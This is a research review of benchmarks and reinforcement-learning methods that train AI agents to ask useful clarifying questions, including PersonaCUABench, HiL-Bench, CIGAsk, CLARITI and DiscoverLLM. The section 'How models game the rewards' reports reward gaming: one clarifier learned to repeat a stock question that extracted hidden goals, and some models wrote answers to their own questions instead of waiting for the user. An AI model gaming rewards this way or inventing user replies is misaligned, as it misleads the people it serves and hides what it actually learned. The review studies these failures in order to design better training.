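Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested whether agents serve different kinds of people equally well. The agents use a web browser to find information or do tasks such as ordering food and sending emails. In each run, a language model plays one of 44 invented users, who differ in traits such as age, education and income, and rewrites a benchmark instruction as that person might put it. The rewritten request can omit a requirement, describe it loosely or add a new one. The agent may ask up to five questions, which the simulated user answers in character.

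Across nine models and 74 tasks, agents met an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rewritten requests. The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting. Its average on the rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, so requiring questions did not clearly help. With the original instructions, it succeeded on 21 of the 36 tasks that involved taking an action when it could choose whether to ask, and on 17 when it had to ask. The simulated users had answered its questions with conditions that were not in the instructions.

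The main experiment helps explain why forced questions did so little. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted. Better questions would not have solved most of the problem either, because in 60% of the cases where a rewritten request lowered the score, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong. In only 17% were the lost points due solely to requirements the user had never mentioned.

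In another 11% of these cases, the agent did what the user wanted but the benchmark recorded a failure. One simulated user, for instance, asked to confirm a fixed price before a job offer went out. The agent prepared the offer and stopped. The user rated it five out of five, but the automatic check gave it zero because no offer had been sent. Tests like this can penalize an agent for respecting a request for a preview.

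### What planted gaps leave out

These studies can't be combined into one rate of under-asking or over-asking, because their agents had different instructions and different opportunities to stay silent.

| Study | Instructions about asking | Tasks on which silence is right |
|---|---|---|
| Elfeki and colleagues | Ask tool provided | None |
| Pu and colleagues | Ask tool provided | 70 of 285, where agents could infer the detail |
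| Wen and colleagues | None | Complete questions, but with no count of needless questions |
| Ji and colleagues | Free to act without confirmation | Some fully explicit instructions |
| Tao and colleagues | None, or a warning about ambiguity | None, although every task has some clear steps |
| Li and colleagues, SWE-Clar | Required to clarify | None |
| Li and colleagues, PersonaCUABench | Up to five questions allowed | Original instructions |

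The last column matters because a test without clear requests can make an agent that always asks look good. Suppose an agent asks on 90% of tasks with an important gap and on 50% of tasks without one. A benchmark where every task has such a gap would measure only the 90%. If one real request in ten has an important gap, then out of 100 requests the agent would ask 9 times when it should and 45 times when it shouldn't, so five out of six interruptions would be needless. Ask-F1 penalizes irrelevant questions within a task, but every task in HiL-Bench needs at least one question. Ambig-SWE includes complete issues as well as vague ones, so it can count both failures to ask and needless questions.

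Planted gaps are also more serious than most real ones, since researchers often choose gaps that make agents fail. When Kim and colleagues made benchmark tasks as sparse as real requests, for instance, success fell only slightly. HiL-Bench's low pass rates therefore show how agents perform when they can't succeed without the missing information, but are little evidence of how often users' requests have such gaps.

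The tests may be too easy in another respect. Pu and colleagues built their benchmark by deleting details, but people also write vague phrases such as "an appropriate colour". In a trial with Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks, pass@3 was 30% when details were deleted and 19% when vague wording replaced them. The researchers suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to guess confidently, whereas it may notice an obvious gap.

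HiL-Bench judges questions against a list of planted gaps, so it can penalize a good question. If an agent asks the simulated human about a real risk that the annotators hadn't thought of, it gets the same reply as if it had asked something pointless, though a real colleague might find the question useful. Low precision can therefore reflect broad or unexpected questions as well as needless ones.

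The simulated users are unusually helpful in other ways. They can fill every planted gap exactly, whereas a real client might not know the answer or might need to ask a manager. PersonaCUABench is closer to real use because its users can add their own conditions, but it still measures completion against the original instruction. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 451 people took the place of simulated customers in an existing benchmark. The simulated customers were more polite and wordier than the people, and they gave more complete information at the start. Agents that can recover missing details from simulated users may therefore have more trouble with real people, who give less information at first and can't always supply the rest when asked.

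## Training agents to ask useful questions

Prompts can make an agent ask more questions, but the extra questions are often needless or don't get the missing detail. Researchers have therefore tried to train agents to ask better ones. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns to do whatever scores well, which may not be exactly what the researchers wanted.

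### Why ordinary training can discourage questions

Developers commonly train models on the preferences of raters, who compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Raters can judge a complete answer immediately, but the benefit of a question appears only in the next turn, which they don't see. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025) that this was why models assume one interpretation of an ambiguous request.

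Automatic tests can have a similar effect. Elfeki and colleagues point out that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly gets the same score as one that asked. Over many attempts, asking should still score higher. An agent that guesses right 60% of the time averages 0.6, while one that asks and gets a correct reply averages 1. But in a training environment with no user, an agent that stops to wait for an answer scores 0, so guessing is the better policy.

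Even when a user is available to answer questions, rewarding only the final answer may teach a model to ask very few. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. GPT-4o played a user who knew what each question meant. When the reward depended only on the final answer, the model asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous requests. With the researchers' full reward, it did so on 87.3%. One likely reason is that the model rarely asked questions to begin with, so there were few to reinforce. The researchers had first trained it to imitate about 1,300 conversations containing clarifying questions, but after that it still asked none on the test.

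Other results suggest that ordinary training doesn't simply make models reluctant to ask. When Li and colleagues prompted the original model to choose between asking and answering, it asked questions about 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small untrained model solely to decide when a customer-service agent should ask. It asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent succeeded slightly less often than without it. Both models asked readily but couldn't tell when a question would help. None of these experiments isolates the effect of raters' preferences, which remain a plausible but unproven part of the explanation.

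### Training for a later payoff

STaR-GATE (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to reward questions for their results. A model questioned a simulated user with hidden preferences, and the researchers then trained it further on the questions that made a good final response more probable. Zhang, Knox and Choi changed how preference labels are assigned by simulating the next turns of the conversation and preferring whichever reply led to the better outcome. CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to longer collaborations, such as writing a document, and scored each reply by how the simulated conversation went afterwards.

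### Paying for each gap found

In HiL-Bench, the researchers know every gap because they planted it, so a program can score each question as the agent asks it. Elfeki and colleagues used this to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Each question q earns

r(q) = +0.3 if it hits an unresolved gap, or −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a resolved one.

The total reward for a task is

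R = Σ r(q) + (gaps found / all gaps).

An agent that finds three of four gaps with five questions earns 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45. The researchers preferred this reward to Ask-F1 itself because Ask-F1 gives a single score at the end and doesn't show which questions were good.

The reward penalizes bad questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, finding another gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, while an irrelevant question subtracts 0.1. Asking is therefore worthwhile if 0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), where p is the probability that the question finds a gap. This holds for any p above about 15%, so an agent could gain by asking questions that will usually be irrelevant. To discourage the agent from staying silent, the researchers also set the final part of the reward to zero if it finds no gaps, but this has no effect on these tasks because the share of gaps found would be zero anyway.

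Elfeki and colleagues trained separate models for databases and coding, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks for each. The table shows the results on the test tasks.

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other domain | Trained on the same domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Database | pass@3 | 11% | – | 24% |
| Coding | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
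| Coding | pass@3 | 1% | – | 7% |

The rise in pass@3 is encouraging because the reward doesn't depend on completing the task. But there were only 30 test tasks, so 7% is about two tasks.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude from the transfer between domains that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, not just patterns specific to databases or code. That may be partly right, but both domains use the same ask tool, with the same simulated human answering questions and rejecting broad ones. The model could have improved in both by learning to phrase questions narrowly. A test with a different simulated human would help separate the two explanations.

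### Crediting what the reply adds

Li and colleagues' method, CIGAsk, needs no list of gaps. It measures how much the user's reply helps to predict the right answer y:

G = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without the reply).

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, which training leaves unchanged. The program limits G to between −0.5 and 2. The reward for an attempt is

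R = F + 0.3 ΣG + B,

where F measures how well the words of the final answer match the right one, from 0 to 1, and ΣG adds up the gains from all the replies. B is a bonus that depends on whether human annotators labelled the request ambiguous:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, for which the answer is 73,260. Suppose the frozen model gives that answer a probability of 0.3 without the reply and 0.9 with it (these two numbers are invented). Then G = log 3 ≈ 1.10, which adds 0.33 to the reward. Four possible attempts would score as follows:

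| Attempt | F | 0.3G | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.63 |
| Guesses 2019 and is right | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.70 |
| Asks for "more context", learns nothing, answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Answers wrongly without asking | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |

A lucky guess now scores much less than a checked answer. The third row shows a weakness, because the agent earns the bonus for a question that achieved nothing. The totals are also simplified. In training, the program compares five attempts at the same request. It spreads the credit for F and B over the whole attempt but assigns the credit for G to the question that earned it.

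Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward to see what each one did:

| Reward | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous requests | Asked, clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and G | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and B | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking. Adding G to it mainly made the questions more useful. On requests where the model asked a question, the average score rose from 0.700 to 0.768. Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

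The Information Gain Reward, which Deng and colleagues developed for agents that use tools, applies the same comparison to a written description of the user's whole goal. After each tool call, a small model called the clarifier reads the conversation and either writes a question or lets the agent continue. If the description has L tokens (words or parts of words), the reward is

R = (1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)].

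The clarifier receives a reward of 0 if it doesn't ask a question. In one episode, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones in size 10 and pay with a particular gift card. Before any question, the average log probability per token of the goal is −3.26. If the clarifier asks the customer to confirm the exchange, the customer repeats what the agent already knew, the average falls to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks for the payment method, the customer gives the gift card number. The average then rises to −2.62, making each token of the goal about 1.9 times as likely on average, and the reward is +0.65.

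The customer's second reply also restated the colour, material and size of both pairs of shoes, so the gift card may not account for all of the +0.65. The measure rewards recovering text, so a long card number can score higher than a single word that matters more to the customer. This is a common problem with using information gain in place of value.

Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on retail tasks and tested it with five different agents on τ-Bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 1.2 questions per task. Success rose by 5.4 percentage points on airline tasks, which the clarifier had never seen, and by 1.4 on retail tasks. The overall average gives the two domains equal weight, although there were 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Weighting every task equally reduces the gain to about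 2.6 points. There was also little room for improvement. One of the agents, Qwen3-8B, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions and on 18% when the user stated everything at the start.

The two methods differ in which model does the scoring. Deng and colleagues score with the clarifier as it trains, so that the reward reflects its own uncertainty. When Li and colleagues tried the equivalent in CIGAsk, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607. They attribute the drop to a measure that shifts as the model changes. Deng and colleagues' reward rose steadily during training with no sign of this problem, but they didn't test a frozen scorer for comparison.

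### Asking about what matters

A question can uncover missing information that doesn't affect the work. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) estimated which missing details affect whether a coding agent succeeds, and which of those details a user could supply.

CLARITI is a model with 8 billion parameters that writes all its questions before a coding agent starts. To train it, researchers first took 112 software issues that experts had judged vague and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 issues with some categories left out, and an agent attempted 700 of the rewrites without asking anything. It resolved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% for the full issues. To divide this loss among the categories, the researchers fitted models that predict success from the categories present. They then calculated each category's Shapley value,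 which is the average change in the prediction when that category is added to the possible combinations of the others. They scaled these values into weights and used them to train CLARITI.

| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10% | 26% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16% | 12% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 20% | 16% |
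| Steps to reproduce the fault | 0.143 | 30% | 20% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 22% | 17% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2% | 6% |

The weights are rough because the categories' margins of error overlap. The researchers argue that the details users most often omit are not the ones that matter most, but the paper is inconsistent about which detail is omitted most often. Its table of categories lists error information, at 65% of the vague issues, while the text gives that figure to expected behaviour. If the table is right, error information is both the most common omission and the most important one.

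GPT-5 judged that a user could answer a question if the answer appeared in the full issue but not in the shortened one. Questions that passed tended to ask for things a user can see or copy, such as an error message or a version number, while those that failed were often about the software's internals, such as the order in which its components run.

CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores:

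R = ¼ (N + D + A + W).

N is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer, D is the share that are neither generic nor near-duplicates, A is the share the user could answer, and W is the average weight of the categories asked about. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on N or D gets no reward. The researchers didn't reward success on the coding task because every set of questions would have required a coding run of up to 30 steps.

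On 250 vague issues, the coding agent resolved 22.4% without asking questions and 41.6% when given the full issue. With CLARITI asking the questions, it resolved 36.8% after an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 35.6% after 5.1 questions with GPT-5. That is a difference of only three issues, so CLARITI's main advantage is that it asks 41% fewer questions. But by the study's own measure, users could usefully answer only about 37% of either model's questions, so roughly two of CLARITI's three questions would still waste the user's time.

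Without A in the reward, success fell to 24.4% and the share of answerable questions fell from 37% to 34%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions distract the coding agent, but the drop in answerable questions seems too small to explain almost all of the lost success.

### How models game the rewards

If a simulated user is too helpful, an agent can get the information it needs without asking good questions. In early experiments, Deng and colleagues used τ-Bench's standard user, which revealed the next part of its hidden goal when asked, "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The clarifier soon learned to ask that repeatedly. For training, the researchers switched to a strict user that answers vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all."

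Rewards can also favour questions that only look useful. If an issue already states that a build fails with exit code 1, a model can ask for the exit code and get credit for an answerable question about an error. To prevent this, CLARITI's reward first checks for redundancy. It then checks for generic questions, because a stock request for version numbers is answerable for almost any issue. These checks depend on a language model's judgement, which the model being trained could also learn to exploit.

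Scoring questions by how good they look also appears risky. Deng and colleagues trained one clarifier on a language model's rankings of questions by quality and relevance. On retail tasks, it did as well as their own method, the Information Gain Reward. On airline tasks, it succeeded only 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% for no clarifier and 17.3% for the Information Gain Reward.

CIGAsk's models sometimes took a different shortcut, writing a question and then a plausible answer to it without waiting for the user. Others restated the request as if it were a question. Li and colleagues found that removing the bonus B roughly doubled the rate of these failures.

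### Requests that need no question

CIGAsk's bonus favours asking even when the agent thinks a request is probably clear. If the probability that the request is ambiguous is p, asking earns an average bonus of 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p), and not asking earns −0.3p, so asking is better whenever p is above one-third. If not asking about a clear request had earned +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would have been one-half.

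This may help explain why the 7-billion-parameter model asked questions about 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, the model would ask about 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones. Most of its questions would be needless. The bonus can't be the only cause, because other models trained with the same reward were much better at distinguishing ambiguous requests from clear ones. Gemma-2-9B asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

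After training, the 7-billion-parameter model rarely asked for clarification on other kinds of question. It did so for 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two general-knowledge sets that it hadn't trained on. Some of its requests were reasonable, such as asking which year the user meant by "who won oscar for best director this month". When it had to answer directly, it did about as well as before training.

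The other studies provide less evidence about clear requests. Elfeki and colleagues trained and tested their model only on tasks with deliberate gaps, so it may have learned that every task has something to ask about. Adding complete tasks would be a simple remedy, since the model would lose 0.1 for every question it asked about them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested CLARITI only on vague issues.

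### From simulated users to people

Li and colleagues found that the training depends on which model simulates the user. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model hardly changed the results. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the trained agent asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, and its answer score fell to 0.677. The researchers checked eight cases by hand and found that the smallest model's reply matched the user's intent in only one. For example, when asked which period it meant, it named the wrong one. An agent that gets such replies learns that asking doesn't help. People also misread questions and give wrong answers, so training on real conversations could also discourage agents from asking unless the reward accounts for these errors.

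The three newer rewards that use likelihoods or planted gaps, along with CLARITI's, were tested with simulated users. CollabLLM provides some evidence that training of this general kind can help people. In a study with 201 participants, it raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Those gains reflect everything the model learned about collaborating, so they don't show how much its questions contributed.

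Real conversations also lack the information these rewards require. HiL-Bench's reward requires a list of gaps, CIGAsk's requires the right answer and a label for ambiguity, and the Information Gain Reward requires a full statement of the goal. Deng and colleagues' derivation explicitly assumes that the user's intent is fixed before the agent asks, which suits requirements the user has but hasn't stated. If the user forms a preference only after seeing a draft, there is no correct text to compare the reply with, so a question that helped the user work out what they wanted could receive no reward.

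## Drafts and options for requirements the user has not yet formed

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim and colleagues describe a user who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal. The user can tell it's wrong but not why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what kind of unique tone, but the user can't say. The model then writes a very personal, emotional draft, which the user finds too much, and a cooler revision, which the user finds too distant. Several turns later, the user realizes that the essay should reveal something personal but stay emotionally restrained.

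The last two drafts helped even though both were wrong, because it is easier to reject a draft than to describe a good one. The user found one draft too intense and the other too cold, and so learned that emotional intensity mattered and roughly how much was right.

### When a question has no answer

In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 AI systems for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. They sorted the details that users leave out into categories that correspond to hidden requirements, emergent requirements and details the user doesn't care about, such as the length of a poem. They found that systems often show users something to react to even when the users already know what they want. An agent that drafts an email to each of three teams, when it could have asked which team the user meant, makes the user read more than necessary.

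In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested how people respond to a question when they lack an answer. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Everyone needed help with at least one feature. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had asked for, and 75% of the time after an explanation. The examples may have helped less than these figures suggest, because the study counted any written answer as a preference and had no comparison group that was asked the question twice without help.

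An example also has to show the feature that the user has yet to form a preference about. Saracay and colleagues built a shopping test in which simulated users could form some preferences only after seeing examples or explanations. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, users got the right product 28% of the time, compared with 57% when questions alone could bring out every preference. The agents showed products but often described them by features the user had already mentioned. When the researchers substituted complete descriptions, the success rate with GPT-4.1 mini rose from 36% to 46%.

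Research on design and writing described this process long before language models. In *The Reflective Practitioner*, Donald Schön wrote that designers try something, look at the result and revise their understanding of the problem. Flower and Hayes (1981) argued that writers build a hierarchy of goals and change it as they write. Dorst and Cross (2001) described problem and solution as developing together, because designers learn what a problem requires by working on partial solutions. Kim and colleagues drew on Flower and Hayes for the hierarchy of goals, and on Schön and Dorst and Cross for the idea that people find out what they want by examining attempts.

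*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found a similar pattern among people writing criteria for grading a language model's outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs before they could say what their criteria were. For instance, two of them wanted every entity in a response to be a proper noun, but settled for most after seeing several responses.

Questions can still help when users haven't yet formed their requirements. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed people about what they wanted from a social media feed, and they preferred the resulting feeds to ones they had described unaided. An interview gives people more chance to reflect than a single question about tone. But answers to abstract questions can be a poor guide to what people like. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared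 the priorities for AI responses that 1,396 people stated in a survey with their ratings of 29,347 responses. Features the survey hadn't mentioned, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely associated with the ratings as the researchers' measures of the qualities it had asked about.

### How DiscoverLLM simulates an undecided user

Kim and colleagues built a simulated user that begins with only a vague idea instead of a full set of answers. They took a finished piece of work, such as a short story, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list the specific requirements it satisfies. The model then made these requirements gradually more general and arranged them in trees that run from broad to specific. Each piece of work had an average of 27 requirements in five or six trees, which covered matters such as subject, tone and structure.

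Let Iₜ be the set of requirements that the simulated user has discovered by turn t. The user can state only these. The requirements within reach, R(Iₜ), are the undiscovered ones directly below a discovered one in a tree. After the model's reply, the set becomes

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {v in R(Iₜ) : the reply asks about v or displays it}.

In the paper's example, the tree runs from "includes an animal" to "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and an indoor setting. With some invented replies, a conversation might go like this:

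1. The user asks for a poem with an animal in it. Only "pet" is within reach.
2. The model writes about a dog. A dog is a pet, so the user realizes that the animal should be a pet. The cat and the indoor setting are now within reach.
3. The model asks, "What type of pet?" The user hasn't discovered "cat", so the most they can say is "maybe another type of pet?"
4. The model offers three openings, about a parrot, a tortoise in a garden and a cat asleep by the stove. The user discovers both the cat and the indoor setting.

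A question can work if it names the missing requirement. "Would you like it to be a cat?" would have succeeded in step 3.

Near misses, which are related but wrong options, also help the user discover a requirement. Each undiscovered requirement has a threshold, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each near miss lowers it by 0.25. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. The dog lowers it to 0.35. If the next reply offers a rabbit and a hamster, their combined 0.5 exceeds the remaining 0.35, and "cat" moves from undiscovered to "emerging". The user can then hint at a smaller animal but can't yet name a cat. Further near misses can make the requirement fully discovered. This represents how people learn what they want by seeing what they don't want.

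The reward for a reply is the number of requirements it brings out, minus a penalty for length:

R = (|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(0.001 × max(0, L − 250), 1),

where L is the reply's length in tokens. (In one later stage of training, the free allowance was 500 tokens instead of 250.) If the three openings in step 4 take 450 tokens, the reward is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A short question that brings out nothing earns 0. The penalty never exceeds 1, so a reply that brings out even one requirement can't score below zero, however long it is.

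This reward can credit a draft for helping the user work out what they want. But the requirements still come from a story that somebody else wrote, so the simulated user mostly gains access to preferences already in the tree rather than forming new ones.

### Where the training helped

Kim and colleagues used this reward to train two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in creative writing, technical writing and drawing with SVG, a code format for images. They compared each trained model with the original, and with the original prompted to help users discover what they want. They also compared the trained Llama with CollabLLM, which other researchers had trained for longer collaborations.

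Each test conversation lasted five turns. The discovery score is the share of requirements the user had discovered by the end, excluding those that every model brought out and those that none did. The table shows the best-scoring model of each kind.

| Task | Model | Best alternative | Best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | Llama | 38.2% | 42.4% |
| Creative writing | Qwen | 39.0% | 45.2% |
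| Technical writing | Llama | 49.1% | 49.0% |
| Technical writing | Qwen | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| SVG drawing | Llama | 45.6% | 51.6% |
| SVG drawing | Qwen | 47.0% | 48.9% |

The comparison slightly favours DiscoverLLM for Qwen, because the researchers could pick the best of four trained versions but of only two alternatives. Even the best DiscoverLLM versions produced final drafts that met only 33% to 39% of the user's most specific requirements, compared with 30% to 36% for the alternatives.

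For Llama, the gain disappeared in technical writing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the articles shared structural conventions that a draft had to follow first, and that DiscoverLLM varied these instead of keeping them. On data visualization code, one of five kinds of work it hadn't trained on, the trained Llama scored 58.8% and CollabLLM 59.4%, but that test used only ten pieces of work, so the difference means little. Across all five kinds, the best trained version scored 54.6% and the best alternative 48.8%.

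Models that relied on questions did poorly. When prompted to help users discover what they want, Qwen offered concrete options, and its creative-writing score rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Given the same prompt, Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and its drawing score fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. CollabLLM, whose training also favoured questions, scored below the original Llama in all three domains.

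Much of this result comes from the test's design, because the researchers made the simulated user unable to answer open questions. A language model also judged whether each question came close enough to a requirement to count, so a more lenient judge might have given questions more credit. DiscoverLLM still led when the researchers replaced the model behind the simulated user with two others. In a separate test with CollabLLM's simulated user, whose requirements are set from the start, the DiscoverLLM version of Llama produced documents closer to the target than the alternatives did. Learning to offer options therefore didn't seem to make it worse at serving users whose requirements are already formed but hidden.

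Offering options at every turn wasn't the best policy either. Versions of Qwen trained only to imitate good conversations tended to keep presenting alternatives. The version with the highest creative-writing score switched more often between offering alternatives and developing a single draft. This fits the poem example, where the user can't discover that the poem should be about a cat until the model has settled on a pet.

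### What 75 people thought of it

Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with the original Qwen, the prompted Qwen or DiscoverLLM. After at least eight turns, participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10. With DiscoverLLM, 84% rated it 8 or higher, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. If the three groups were the same size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, a difference of one person between DiscoverLLM and the original model.

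In their comments, participants said that the original Qwen carried out commands reliably but repeated itself and made only minor changes. The prompted version gave some people ideas, but others felt that it wasted time before starting. DiscoverLLM's users liked its suggestions and were more satisfied by the third turn, although some found the options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised". One complained that the model removed an idea completely when asked to adjust it.

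The complaint about standardised options suggests a limit to offering several drafts, since three in much the same tone give the user little more to react to than one. In the simulations too, the models' options often lacked enough variety to help.

### Keeping track of revised requirements

Once a draft brings out a requirement, the agent has to add it without losing the earlier ones. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75 programming tasks from existing benchmarks. A simulated developer opens with a short, vague request and approves almost any reasonable plan. When the agent submits its work, the developer inspects the code and asks for one change at a time. The researchers modelled this behaviour on the most common type of user in SWE-chat's records of real sessions.

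The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed with the full instructions and with the simulated developer.

| Model | Full instructions | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 19% |

Success roughly halved for the two strongest models, and their cost per task rose two- to fourfold. But they usually did find out what the developer wanted. A language model graded their code against a list of goals for each task and found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eventually addressed more than 90% of them on average. They could still fail, because missing one goal in ten can be enough to fail the tests.

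Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs. About a third of the labels were for bugs in code for requirements the agent had understood. Another third were for requirements the developer had stated but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings made up 14%, and requirements the developer never mentioned only 12%. In one run, the developer asked for a notification whenever the program cancelled a consumer of a message queue, and later for a way to promote one consumer over another. The agent added the promotion but didn't make the program notify the consumer that lost its place.

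Kimi K2.6 had more trouble learning the requirements in the first place. In most runs, it submitted its work after the first correction, before the developer could ask for anything else.

The slow release of requirements doesn't explain most of the drop in scores for the strongest models. The researchers also tested a more cooperative simulated user that explained the requirements when the agent asked. When the same model played both simulated users, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed 29% of the tasks with the cooperative user, compared with 25% and 23% with the demanding developer. All four figures are far below the scores with full written instructions. One possible reason is that the cooperative user, which paraphrased the requirements, left out exact details that the tests checked.

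Feedback was more effective in *Asuka-Bench* (2026), which tested eight models on building websites from vague requests. Three rounds of feedback largely made up for the vague start. The quality of a model's first version had little to do with how well it repaired its work, so a good first draft is weak evidence that an agent will revise well.

In SWE-Interact, the simulated developer has the complete specification from the start but is instructed to withhold most of it until it sees code, so the requirements only seem to the agent to emerge during the work. The developer's requests are therefore all part of one consistent plan. A real developer who forms a requirement after seeing the code may contradict an earlier request, and the agent would then also have to work out which request still applies.

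### When a polished draft narrows the user's ideas

A draft that helps a user discover one preference may keep them from considering others. Designers call this fixation, and Jansson and Smith demonstrated it by giving one group an example solution along with a design problem. That group produced about as many designs as a group that saw no example, but their designs resembled the example more closely.

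Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether using an image generator would reduce people's fixation on an example. They asked 60 people to sketch as many chatbot avatars as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone saw an example with 14 distinctive features. One group worked unaided, another could search Google Images, and the third could use the image generator Midjourney. The Midjourney group copied more of the example's features than the other groups did. It also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than the unaided group. Time spent writing prompts could explain the smaller number of ideas but not the copying. Some participants stopped fixating on the example but then fixated on Midjourney's images.

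This test involved inventing ideas, not finding out what one person wants, and it used a 2023 image generator. But an agent that opens with one complete, polished draft creates similar conditions. The user may spend the rest of the conversation adjusting that draft when a different approach would have suited them better.

One remedy is to show several contrasting drafts before developing any of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Dow and colleagues, who found that designers who worked on several prototypes in parallel got better and more varied results. Another is to keep early drafts rough. *Inkspire* (2025), a sketching tool for designers, shows AI-generated images in less detail for this reason. But a rough outline of a report wouldn't have alerted the user to the salary figures on page three, so the agent still has to show a detailed version before it sends anything.

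### Whether options reveal preferences or create them

Options may also change what the user wants, so that a different set would have led them to want something else. Ram and colleagues call this "candidate steering". If the model had answered the request for a unique tone with one comic draft and one tragic draft, the user might have settled on gentle humour and been just as pleased with the essay.

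DiscoverLLM's simulations can't detect this, because their simulated users discover wants they already have rather than forming new ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their wants entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence.

The researchers did check the related assumption that users keep a requirement once they have discovered it. A language model flagged possible reversals in the 75 conversations from the user study, and the researchers reviewed every flagged case. They confirmed reversals in four conversations, including a switch from free verse to rhyme. The check could have missed reversals that the model didn't flag, and sessions averaged only about 15 minutes, which left users little time to change their minds. More importantly, users might also keep a requirement that the options had steered them toward, so a low number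 of reversals can't show that users found their own preferences.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of steering. The researchers analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about the effects of social media on society. An assistant built on GPT-3 was designed to suggest text that favoured one side. Topics that appeared in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. In 19 interviews, writers said they felt in full control and hadn't noticed any influence.

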